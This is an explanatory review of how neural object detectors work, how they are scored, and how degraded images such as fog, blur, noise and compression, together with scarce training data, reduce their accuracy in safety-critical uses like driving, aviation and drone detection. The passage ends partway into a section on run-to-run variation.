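# Robustness of object detectors to degraded images and scarce training data in safety-critical roles

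## How object detectors work and how they are scored

An object detector is a model, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes. Each box has a class label, such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars, drones, aircraft and robots use detectors to identify what is around them, and other software brakes, steers or stops a moving arm based on that list.

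Detectors learn from images on which people have drawn the correct boxes. Most of these images are sharp and well lit, and there are a great many of them for common objects. On a working vehicle, fog, blur, sensor noise, glare and dirt on the lens remove detail before the camera's images reach the detector. Training images may also be scarce for some of the objects that matter most, such as a person lying in the road or a helicopter parked near a runway. Research on robustness measures how much accuracy a detector loses under these conditions and how much of it better training can restore.

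### One image, step by step

Faster R-CNN is a good example of how a detector works because its steps are separate. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes how the detector processes a typical image of about 1,000 by 600 pixels.

First, a convolutional network turns the pixels into features by sliding a stack of small learned filters over the picture. Early filters respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns such as a wheel or a pair of legs. The result is a coarse grid of roughly 60 by 40 positions, with a few hundred numbers at each. Neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so a distant pedestrian may span only one or two positions.

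The network next proposes candidate boxes, starting from nine templates (three sizes in three shapes) at every grid position, or about 20,000 for the whole image. It gives each template a score for containing an object of any kind, and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000 boxes, and when the detector is in use, the 300 with the highest scores go on to the second stage. There, another part of the network scores each box for every class, plus "background", and adjusts its edges again.

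The system then discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold that the engineers choose. Finally, it removes duplicates, usually with non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next-highest box left. The clean-up among the candidates follows the same rule. NMS can delete one person's box when two people walk close together.

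The full detection process took 198 milliseconds per image with the larger of Ren and colleagues' two networks, running on a graphics card of the period. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres in that time.

### Four kinds of detector

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors, of which YOLO is the best known, skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes a single network that divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, together with the class scores, in one pass. It ran at 45 images per second, but it placed boxes less accurately and struggled with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. Redmon and colleagues trained its confidence score to equal the chance that the box holds an object multiplied by how well the box fits, so a score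 of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that a pedestrian is there.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector designed to avoid duplicate boxes. It uses a transformer, the network design behind large language models, and always outputs a fixed number of predictions, usually more than the number of objects in an image. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, and the detector learns to label every unpaired prediction "no object". A second box on the same pedestrian therefore counts as an error in training, so the finished detector doesn't need NMS. The first version of DETR did worse than Faster R-CNN on small objects.

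All of these detectors work from a fixed list of classes. A text-prompted detector instead accepts class names as words at run time, because its training tied image regions to language. *Grounding DINO* (Liu et al., 2023) reached an average precision (AP, an accuracy score out of 100) of 52.5 on COCO, the standard public benchmark of everyday photographs, without training on any COCO images. Its mean AP on ODinW, a mixed collection of other datasets, was only 26.1. *YOLOE-26* (2026) argues that such models are practical for robotics, farming and inspection, where the list of objects keeps changing and retraining each time is impractical.

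All four kinds are in use in 2026. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance among the applications of Faster R-CNN. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, though they work for the company that makes it. The five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 AP on COCO and take 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image. YOLO26 has also dropped NMS, which makes the YOLO and DETR families more alike than they were. *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026) already applies YOLO27 to orchards.

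*RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) presents a transformer detector that passed 60 AP on COCO at real-time speed. Robinson and colleagues also fine-tuned and tested detectors on 100 other datasets, where the medium RF-DETR averaged 61.7 AP against 57.0 for the medium YOLO11, and larger YOLO models barely did better than small ones. Grounding DINO scored 62.3 but took about 310 milliseconds per image in less optimised software, which is too slow for most applications involving motion. They concluded that recent detectors fit COCO too closely. They were comparing their own model with its rivals, but their warning applies to work on degraded images, where most of the evidence also comes from benchmarks.

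### From boxes to a score

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A predicted box that is the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5, a common minimum for a match.

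Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, set out the rest of the procedure. Each true object can match only one prediction; if several overlap it enough, the one with the highest score gets the match. A matched prediction is a true positive (TP). A leftover prediction is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and a leftover object is a false negative (FN), or miss. Then

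precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

Suppose an image contains five pedestrians, and two detectors each return six boxes. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest score. Each row gives the precision and recall for a threshold that keeps that box and every box above it.

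| Box | A: score | A: match? | A: precision | A: recall | B: score | B: match? | B: precision | B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | yes | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.94 | yes | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.85 | no | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.88 | yes | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.74 | no | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.71 | yes | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.61 | yes | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.43 | no | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.57 | yes | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.36 | no | 0.60 | 0.6 |
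| 6 | 0.52 | yes | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.31 | no | 0.50 | 0.6 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. By convention, each level of recall is assigned the highest precision that the detector achieves at that recall or above, which removes dips from the curve. Detector A has precision 1 up to a recall of 0.2 and precision 0.67 from there to 0.8. It never reaches a higher recall, so its precision counts as 0 beyond that point. Its AP is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.6. Detector B has precision 1 up to a recall of 0.6 and 0 beyond, so its AP is also 0.6.

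In a car, each detector has to run at a single threshold. At 0.5, detector A misses one pedestrian and raises two false alarms, while B misses two and raises none. At 0.7, A misses four of the five pedestrians and B still misses two. Lowering B's threshold never helps, because none of its remaining boxes is on a person. Both detectors have the same AP, which doesn't change with the chosen threshold because it sums over all thresholds.

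In *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) compare three hypothetical detectors that all have an average precision (AP) of 0.5. The first finds half the objects and makes no false alarms. The second finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box to each, and the third falls between these two.

AP also doesn't help in choosing the confidence threshold. Raising the threshold removes part of the precision-recall curve, so AP is highest when the threshold is close to zero. Robinson and colleagues used 0.01 for the YOLO models, the standard setting for benchmark runs, whereas one video system cited by Oksuz and colleagues kept only boxes above 0.8. The 2020 paper by Oksuz and colleagues also found that the best threshold differs between classes, so a single threshold for pedestrians and trucks will usually be wrong for one of them.

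COCO computes AP at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, and averages the results, so a detector can lose AP because its boxes are less accurate even if it still finds every object. The mean over classes is called mAP, although many papers also call it AP. AP is unreliable for rare classes. COCO's 2017 validation set has only nine examples of toasters, so finding or missing one changes recall by 11 percentage points. Studies of degraded images add the derived scores mPC and rPC, which average accuracy over many kinds of damage. Some newer scores weight each error by its effect on the planner, the part of the system that chooses a path.

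### What a miss and a false alarm cost

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs, and that differs a good deal between roles.

If a car's detector misses an object, the car can hit it. *Image Synthesisation and Data Augmentation for Safe Object Detection* (Vidimlic, Levin and colleagues, 2021) describes a Tesla in autonomous mode that hit a truck because its detection system did not distinguish the white truck from the sky. A false alarm at speed is also dangerous, because the car may brake hard and be hit from behind.

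Their own subject is aircraft landing, and they cite International Civil Aviation Organization figures that attribute 48% of accidents in 2018 to runway-safety events, which include collisions with obstacles and vehicles straying onto the runway. Missing an obstacle or vehicle there could be catastrophic. A false alarm makes the aircraft go around for another approach, which uses extra fuel and time and is unwelcome in bad weather. Drones face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, with less at stake and often a much smaller onboard computer.

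A low threshold, by contrast, suits search work, as long as it doesn't produce so many false alarms that operators stop checking them properly. If a detector misses a person in the water, the crew may move on and not come back, whereas a false alarm only requires an operator to look again. The same reasoning applies to finding children in poor camera footage, the task of *Enhancing YOLOv11n for Reliable Child Detection in Noisy Surveillance Footage* (2026).

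If a detector on an industrial robot or construction machine misses a worker, the worker can be injured. A false alarm stops the machine. One such stop does little harm, but if false alarms happen every hour, the operators have a motive to switch the safeguard off.

### Training, and images unlike the training set

Before a network learns to draw boxes, it learns general visual features from a much larger collection of images, a step called pre-training. Redmon and colleagues spent about a week training most of their network to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, then converted it into a detector. Newer models start from networks trained on web-scale image collections. When Robinson and colleagues switched to one of these, DINOv2, AP on COCO rose from 51.6 to 53.6, and they also report a clear benefit on small datasets.

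Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of images for the task at hand. Starting from ImageNet features, Ren and colleagues reached 69.9 mAP on the PASCAL VOC benchmark with only about 5,000 images of 20 classes. Adding a second year of VOC data raised the score to 73.2, and adding COCO images raised it to 78.8. Most of the effort goes into labelling. In Vidimlic and colleagues' study, two people spent two weeks drawing boxes on about 3,300 airport images. Fine-tuning can also narrow a model. A text-prompted detector, for example, loses some of its ability to find objects outside the task.

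Augmentation enlarges a training set by adding altered copies of its images. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2026) used a typical set of alterations: mosaics that join several images into one, mirroring, shifts of up to 10%, changes of scale, and blanked-out patches that imitate objects blocking the view. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) added blur and changes of brightness. Each alteration reflects an assumption about what the camera will see. Robinson and colleagues warn against turning images upside down when training a person detector for cars, because the detector may then mistake reflections in puddles for people.

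Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it receives in use. It can come from a new city, the first snow, or the camera itself. *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance* (2025) describes how the lenses of car cameras drift out of focus with age and temperature.

Vidimlic and colleagues measured an artificial shift of this kind. Their Faster R-CNN scored a mean of 50.3 AP across classes on ordinary airport images and 32.2 on a test set with software-made snow, rain, fog, blur and changed light. After further training on images altered in the same way, it scored 47.7 on the harder set. Part of the first drop may be due to composite pictures with pasted-in aircraft and vehicles, which the harder set also contained. The results differed widely between classes. AP for runways fell from 69.0 to 56.5 and recovered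 to 67.7 with the extra training, while AP for people fell from 54.9 to 20.3 and recovered only to 31.5.

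## How degraded images make detectors fail

In Vidimlic and colleagues' airport test, simulated weather hurt the detection of people far more than the detection of runways, probably in large part because a person fills very little of the image while a runway fills much of it.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts image degradations by the stage at which they arise: the environment, the optics and sensor, the camera's processing and compression, and the transfer of data to the computer. Each stage removes different information from the image.

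### Fog and rain

Fog droplets scatter part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, so less of it arrives. They also scatter daylight from elsewhere into the camera, which lays a pale veil over the picture. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the standard optical formula for both effects, applied pixel by pixel:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

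J is the brightness of the pixel in clear air, I is its brightness in fog, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the distance d, and faster in thicker fog, which has a larger β.

If β is 0.02 per metre, then t = exp(−1) at 50 metres, so 37% of an object's light arrives. At 150 metres, t = exp(−3), and only 5% arrives. If a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 50 on a scale of 0 to 255, the wall behind it 120, and the fog 220, then at 50 metres the coat appears at about 157 and the wall at 183. At 150 metres they appear at about 211.5 and 215. The veil adds the same amount to both, so the difference between them is multiplied by t, falling from 70 to about 26 at 50 metres and about 3.5 at 150 metres.

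The pedestrian's outline is still in the right place, but a detector's early filters respond to differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and at 150 metres the fog has reduced those differences to a twentieth of what they were in clear air. The reduction depends only on the product of β and d, so fog twice as thick has the same effect at half the distance.

Rain and falling snow act partly like thin fog, but their streaks and flakes also hide small patches of the scene and create edges of their own.

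### The lens and the shutter

Dirt and water drops on the lens hide or distort whole regions of the image. Defocus spreads the light from each point of the scene over a patch of pixels, so fine texture disappears first and small shapes merge with their surroundings.

Müller (2025), in *Impact of Visual Range Optical Blur Aberrations on Deep Learning based Models*, argues that test software often oversimplifies that patch by modelling it as an evenly lit disk. Real lenses also produce coma, which gives points a comet-like tail, and astigmatism, which stretches them in one direction. The shape of the blur varies between colours and from the centre of the picture to its corners. Müller built two benchmarks, OpticsBench, which varies one aberration at a time, and LensCorruptions, which combines them as real lenses do. When Müller compared these blurs with a matching disk, overall accuracy differed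 by up to 5% and accuracy for single classes by up to 30%. Those figures are for image classification, where a model only has to name the main object, but the thesis also applies blur that varies across the picture to driving images and tests several detectors on them.

Motion blur arises while the shutter is open. If the picture slides sideways by k pixels during the exposure, each pixel ends up as the average of k neighbours in its row:

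B(x) = [I(x) + I(x+1) + … + I(x+k−1)] / k

If an image moves at 300 pixels per second during a 30-millisecond exposure, each blurred pixel is an average of k = 9 pixels. For a lamp post three pixels wide and 150 levels brighter than its background, at most three of those nine pixels belong to the post, so its contrast drops from 150 to 50 and it smears over 11 pixels. A van 60 pixels wide keeps its full contrast in the middle and blurs only at the edges. An object narrower than k keeps a fraction of its contrast equal to its width divided by k, which is one reason small objects are lost first.

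The effect of blur also depends on its direction. Sideways blur barely changes a long horizontal edge, such as the bottom of a lorry's trailer, because it averages pixels that were already alike. But it wipes out thin vertical features such as posts and legs.

Once glare pushes a pixel to its maximum value, more light can't change it, so everything inside the glare has the same brightness and no later processing can recover what was there. Fog, by contrast, leaves the pedestrian's faint outline in the pixel values, at least until the sensor adds noise.

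### The sensor and the software behind it

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that lands on a pixel varies by chance. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical variation is √N, which is 1% of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. This is why night images look grainy. The sensor's electronics add a second, roughly constant amount of noise, and Kar and colleagues model the two together. Noise creates thousands of tiny false edges that the detector's early filters respond to. It also hides weak contrasts. Random variation of five brightness levels hides a pedestrian who differs from the wall behind them by 3 or 4 levels, but not one who differs by 70.

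The camera then corrects the colours and usually compresses the picture, often as a JPEG. Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Matters*, explain that JPEG separates brightness from colour, cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and rewrites each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strengths of these patterns and discards the finest ones. On their driving images, a quality setting of 50 made the data about 16 times smaller, and a setting of 5 made them about 60 times smaller. A distant pedestrian who occupies one or two blocks consists almost entirely of the fine patterns that JPEG rounds or discards. Strong compression also makes the borders between blocks visible, which adds a grid of edges that was not in the scene.

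Faulty memory or a bad cable can corrupt the image on its way to the computer. Becker and colleagues found that camera and system faults can make a detector fail abruptly, in ways that the usual synthetic corruptions don't reproduce well.

### Why distance counts twice

An object's height in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance. With a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a person 1.75 metres tall is 35 pixels high at 50 metres and 12 at 150 metres. Positions on Faster R-CNN's grid are 16 pixels apart, so the more distant person is shorter than the space between two positions. In fog, that person also has a seventh of the contrast of the nearer one. Noise also affects small objects more, because the network has fewer pixels over which to average it out.

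Measurements mostly support this. When Steinhauser and colleagues ran YOLO11 on compressed and computer-rendered versions of driving images, its accuracy fell most for small objects.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested the prediction that fog harms detection of small drones (under 50 pixels) more than larger ones, but the results for an ordinary detector did not support it. In the heaviest fog, the detector's scores for small, medium and large drones fell by 96.0%, 98.3% and 97.5% from their clear-sky levels. Losses this close to total leave little room for a difference between sizes. The fog also depended on a pixel's position in the image rather than the drone's distance, so small and large drones near the centre received about the same amount. A second detector, trained on foggy images, did lose more on small drones than on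 large ones (86.8% against 76.9%). Enlarging the ordinary detector's input images from 640 to 1,280 pixels across worsened its results for small drones in both clear air and fog, presumably because it had learned what drones look like at the smaller size.

### Misses, wrong labels and misplaced boxes

*Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) compares detectors object by object, using error types from the earlier TIDE toolbox. An object has the wrong label if a box overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5 but has a different class. It has a misplaced box if the class is right but the IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5. If no box comes that close, the detector has missed the object.

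The type of error depends on what information survives the degradation. Fog and noise weaken all the evidence for an object at once, so its confidence score falls below the threshold and the detector outputs no box. Moderate blur or compression may preserve the coarse shape of a vehicle but remove the details that distinguish a bus from a lorry, which makes a wrong label more likely. Motion blur and partial obstruction hide the object's edges, so the detector draws the box inaccurately.

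Fog mainly makes detectors miss objects. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of YOLO11 on clear images of small drones against the sky and tested them in five densities of synthetic fog. These densities can't be converted to visibility in metres because the software estimates only relative distances. At the farthest point of an image, 67% of the light gets through the lightest simulated fog and 3% gets through the heaviest. Recall fell much more steeply than precision because the detectors missed more and more drones but did not report many more false ones. AP averaged over strict IoU thresholds fell further than AP at 0.5, so the remaining boxes also fitted the drones less well.

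The same experiment shows how suddenly this can happen. Pouladi and colleagues fed the boxes to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame, and scored it by subtracting misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups from a perfect 1. On one video, the smallest YOLO11 model scored 1.00 in clear air, 0.98 in the lightest fog, 0.27 in medium fog and 0 in the heaviest. The next size up still scored 0.99 in medium fog but also dropped to 0 in the heaviest.

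Other degradations can add detections as well as remove them. Steinhauser and colleagues show a heavily compressed street scene in which YOLO11 reports objects that it did not report in the original. Theodoridis and colleagues added medium noise to COCO images and ran a detector with a network designed to be robust. It lost many objects, as expected, but found a few that it had missed in the clean versions. The team calls these new detections unexpected and does not explain them. The objects may already have had scores close to the level needed for a match, and the noise happened to push them over it.

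When a vehicle's detector misses an object, nothing in its output marks the error. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that a badly degraded image may produce few boxes or none. An empty list of detections from a camera in thick fog is identical to one from a clear view of an empty road.

### The 2019 benchmark

The standard way to measure how degraded images affect detectors comes from *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019). The paper adapts 15 synthetic corruptions from an earlier image classification benchmark to work on images of any size. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic warping). Each comes at five levels of severity,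 so every test image has 75 corrupted versions. The rules forbid training on any of the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how detectors perform on unfamiliar kinds of damage.

Two scores sum up the result. Write P(c,s) for the detector's accuracy under corruption c at severity s. The mean performance under corruption is the average over all 75 combinations, and the relative performance divides this by the accuracy on clean images:

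mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c,s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

These are the results for Faster R-CNN with ordinary training:

| Test images | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

The PASCAL score in the first row is not quite comparable with the other two, because it accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while they also reward a tighter fit. COCO and Cityscapes use the same measure, and the detector starts from almost the same accuracy on both. On degraded images, it keeps half of that accuracy on COCO's everyday photographs and a third on Cityscapes' street scenes, which are the relevant test for anyone building a car. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects, which fits the argument about distance.

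rPC needs care, because a detector can raise it by being worse on clean images. Michaelis and colleagues trained one version of Faster R-CNN only on images repainted in the styles of various paintings, and its rPC on COCO was 65.6%, well above the ordinary detector's. Its mPC was 14.1, well below the ordinary 18.2. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC for good reason.

They also tested the ordinary detector on Foggy Cityscapes, where software adds fog according to the distance of each part of the scene. AP fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. In the thickest fog, the one in the worked example above, the detector lost nearly half its AP.

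### How much the pixels change is a poor guide

On PASCAL VOC, Michaelis and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how much a corruption changes the pixels and how much it harms detection, and corruptions that changed the pixels more tended to do less harm (a correlation of 0.45 between the size of the change and relative performance under corruption, rPC). Their fog and brightness corruptions alter nearly every pixel, but neighbouring pixels change together, so local patterns survive. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white, which is a small total change but disrupts the local patterns that the detector's early filters pick up.

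SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, did slightly better, at 0.48 and in the right direction.

Steinhauser and colleagues had more success with LPIPS, a measure that compares the two pictures' features inside a neural network. Its correlation with mAP was −0.74, against −0.54 for the squared pixel error. Larger pixel errors did go with lower accuracy in their data, but this doesn't really conflict with the other study, because they compared compressed and rendered versions of 2,126 driving images, a much narrower range of changes than fog to impulse noise. They also took YOLO11's output on the original image as the truth, so their mAP measures how far the output changed, even where the original detection was wrong. LPIPS may work because it resembles the first stages of a detector, but it needs the undamaged picture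 for comparison, which a car driving in fog doesn't have.

### Newer detectors

Detectors have improved a great deal on clean images since 2019. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports how several ordinarily trained models perform on COCO and its corrupted version, COCO-C, and these results can be compared with the older ones.

| Detector | Tested by | Clean AP | AP on COCO-C | Points lost | Share kept |
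|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, small backbone | Michaelis and colleagues | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, large backbone | Michaelis and colleagues | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | Michaelis and colleagues | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | *Suppress and Diversify* | 37.6 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 47% |
| Cascade R-CNN | *Suppress and Diversify* | 40.5 | 18.9 | 21.6 | 47% |
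| YOLOv5s | *Suppress and Diversify* | 39.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 50% |
| YOLOv8s | *Suppress and Diversify* | 46.1 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 55% |

Clean AP in the table ranges from 36 to 51, but the number of points lost to corruption stays between about 18 and 22. Michaelis and colleagues had already noticed this among versions of Faster R-CNN. Corruptions other than blur lowered AP by a roughly fixed amount, however good the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. The pattern seems to extend to the YOLO models. Better detectors therefore also do better on damaged images and have a higher rPC, but the gap between clean and damaged images has hardly closed.

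A newer version does not guarantee more robustness either. Adli, Bujaković and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of YOLO models for object detection in remote sensing images*, tested seven YOLO models on aerial pictures with ten levels each of noise, blur and two kinds of compression. YOLOv9 was the most robust. YOLOv7 and the later YOLOv10 were the least robust, and YOLO11 performed poorly on noisy images. In the 2026 paper on self-aware detection, Becker and colleagues found that YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer detector RT-DETR all lost accuracy steadily as the degradation became more severe.

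Text-prompted detectors are more flexible about classes but no safer on degraded images. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that the mAP of one such detector, YOLO-World, fell to almost zero under the stronger levels of noise and pixelation.

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measured how bad conditions can get before a detector fails. They increased seven synthetic effects in steps of 2.5% and recorded the intensity at which each detector's output first differed from its output on the clean image. Averaged over all effects, this intensity was 71.9% for Faster R-CNN, 43.5% for YOLO11s and 43.0% for YOLOv5s. In snow, the older YOLOv5s did better than the newer YOLO11s, failing at 19% rather than 15%.

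Faster R-CNN's lead doesn't match the table, where two of its three versions keep a smaller share of their accuracy than YOLOv8s and the third keeps only slightly more. The measurements differ, since Pettersen and Zhu's method scores a detector higher for not changing its answer, whether or not the answer was right. They also used only 100 images, and some of their effects were uneven. With snow, every model's confidence dropped sharply at the first step and then gradually rose, which they blame on the software that drew the snow. The result gives more reason to doubt simple rankings than to go back to Faster R-CNN.

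Hardware faults need separate tests. A 2024 results page, *systematic evaluation results*, covers twelve detectors tested on COCO and on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, with 16 corruptions that imitate faults in the camera's sensor and image processing. Faults that shifted the colours were especially harmful, and a high mAP on clean images did not protect detectors against the corruptions. Transformer detectors were less likely to miss objects than one-stage and two-stage detectors.

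Training data also affect which kinds of image degradation reduce a detector's accuracy. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* found that models trained on COCO were robust to changes in lighting, which COCO's varied photographs already contain, but less robust to noise and strong blur. Models trained on a small set of tool pictures were less affected by blur. The tools kept their recognisable shapes and colours, and the scenes contained little else that could be mistaken for them.

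That may help explain the most reassuring result on blur. *SS-SFR* (2024) blurred images from Virtual KITTI, a computer-rendered copy of real street scenes, and found that mAP dropped by only 0.6% for Faster R-CNN, 1.5% for YOLOF (a one-stage detector) and 1.9% for DETR. The paper suggests that an out-of-focus camera may not matter much to a self-driving car. That is a lot to conclude from rendered scenes, which have cleaner surfaces than real streets and repeat the same few kinds of vehicle. Still, the result shows that visible blur doesn't always cause a large drop in mAP.

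### What a severity level means

Much of this evidence comes from tests that use software to degrade clean images at severity levels from 1 to 5. Becker and colleagues examined three collections of these degradations, 59 in all, and measured how strong each level is. Their main criticism is that the level numbers mean little outside their own collection.

Two of the collections include Gaussian blur, but at level 3 one version produces nearly three times the squared pixel error of the other, and at level 1 the weaker version has no measurable effect. Higher levels aren't always more severe, even in the collection that Michaelis and colleagues used, where elastic warping produces much less squared pixel error at level 3 than at level 2. In one of the other collections, a "colour shift" left the picture unchanged at all five levels, so a detector would lose no accuracy on that test even if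 real colour shifts made it fail.

Elastic warping also moves objects within the image without moving their ground-truth boxes, so a detector that correctly follows a moved object can lose points. Because this is one of the 15 corruptions in the 2019 benchmark, a small part of every mPC score reflects mismatched labels rather than weakness in the detector.

Becker and colleagues also object to grouping degradations by appearance alone. Defocus, motion blur and excessive smoothing by the camera's software all look like blur, but they differ in how they vary across the picture and in what makes them worse. A detector that withstands one may fail under another. Their taxonomy therefore classifies each degradation by both its cause and its visible effect, which yields 12 groups. When they ran YOLOv10 on all three collections, the 2019-style corruptions generally reduced performance more than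 corruptions of the same nominal severity designed for studies of how people judge picture quality. This is to be expected, since the 2019-style corruptions were designed as a stress test.

Two other groups of researchers criticise how benchmarks degrade images. Kar and colleagues object that the usual corruptions ignore distance: fog is as thick in front of a nearby car as in front of a far one, and motion blur smears everything equally, although distant objects shift less when a camera moves sideways. They use measured or estimated depth to correct this. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) criticises most benchmarks for adding noise or darkness to a finished picture. In a real camera, these arise before the processing software runs, and the software then alters them. The paper's own benchmark applies the damage to raw sensor data.

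Even with better placement, most tests apply only one degradation at a time. On a wet night, sensor noise, motion blur, headlight glare and drops on the lens occur together and interact. Becker and colleagues warn that the order in which software applies several degradations can change the result, and they used single degradations in their main experiments to make the severity levels easier to interpret. An mPC score also doesn't correspond to a visibility in metres or a rate of rainfall, so an engineer can't use it to decide in what weather a vehicle should stop.

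## What small training sets do to a detector

Software can make 75 degraded versions of a clean photograph, but they all show the same street, pedestrian and camera angle. A detector also has to learn from different streets and pedestrians, and for many safety-critical tasks those photographs either don't exist or have no labels.

### Why labelled images are scarce

Some dangerous situations are so rare that a test car may drive for months without meeting one, such as a person lying in the road. Others happen where a photographer can't easily go, such as an active runway or a burning building. In *Performance optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for robust drone detection*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) train detectors to spot intruding drones in camera images, and they name bad weather and privacy rules among the obstacles to collecting real pictures.

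Labelling is slow even when the pictures exist. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) combines 100 datasets from a public website into a benchmark. The datasets came with labels, but checking, correcting and preparing them still took 1,693 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person.

A dataset can also have many images but little variety. Lenhard and colleagues recorded 18,931 real images in two sets, but the images show a single drone model, and each set comes from only two camera positions. In *Influences and Training Strategies for Effective Object Detection in Challenging Environments* (2025), a study of swimmer detection, 1,500 aerial pictures show the same two swimmers in the same calm lake in direct sunlight.

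### Learning the background along with the object

A detector overfits when it learns details of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. Training doesn't specify which pixels matter. If every swimmer in the training images is in the same lake, the colour of the water predicts a swimmer about as well as the shape of a head and arms does. Testing on more pictures from the same day won't reveal the mistake, because they show the same water.

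The swimmer researchers split their images into thirds for training, validation and testing, so the same two people almost certainly appear in all three. When they added 1,041 pictures from two indoor pools, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 68.5 to 98.1, a gain they attribute to greater variety. This explanation is plausible, but the paper also describes the comparison as one between low and high image resolution. If pool pictures were also added to the test set, the test may have become easier too.

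The drone study gives better evidence because it tests detectors at a new site. Lenhard and colleagues trained five ordinary YOLO models on computer-rendered images mixed with real ones from a public collection, DUT Anti-UAV. The models missed 9.5% to 11.7% of drones in other images from that collection. At the team's own site, the models missed 21.5% to 24.1% in scenes with mostly buildings and 16.6% to 40.6% in scenes with mostly trees. Some of the increase occurs because trees hide drones from any detector.

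The team also examined its own detector's false alarms. The detector combines YOLO with a network designed to find camouflaged animals. In one camera view, windows accounted for 75–80% of the false alarms. In another, buildings and vegetation together accounted for about 90%. A fixed camera films the same window all day, so this kind of mistake recurs in frame after frame. Ignoring everything smaller than 16 by 16 pixels cut false alarms from 25.8% of detections to 6.7% in one version, but it also meant the detector no longer had to find very small drones.

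### Results that change from run to run

Chance affects training through the order of the images, the starting values of any new layers, and which examples were labeled, which matters a great deal in a small dataset. Researchers measure this effect by repeating the training with different random seeds.

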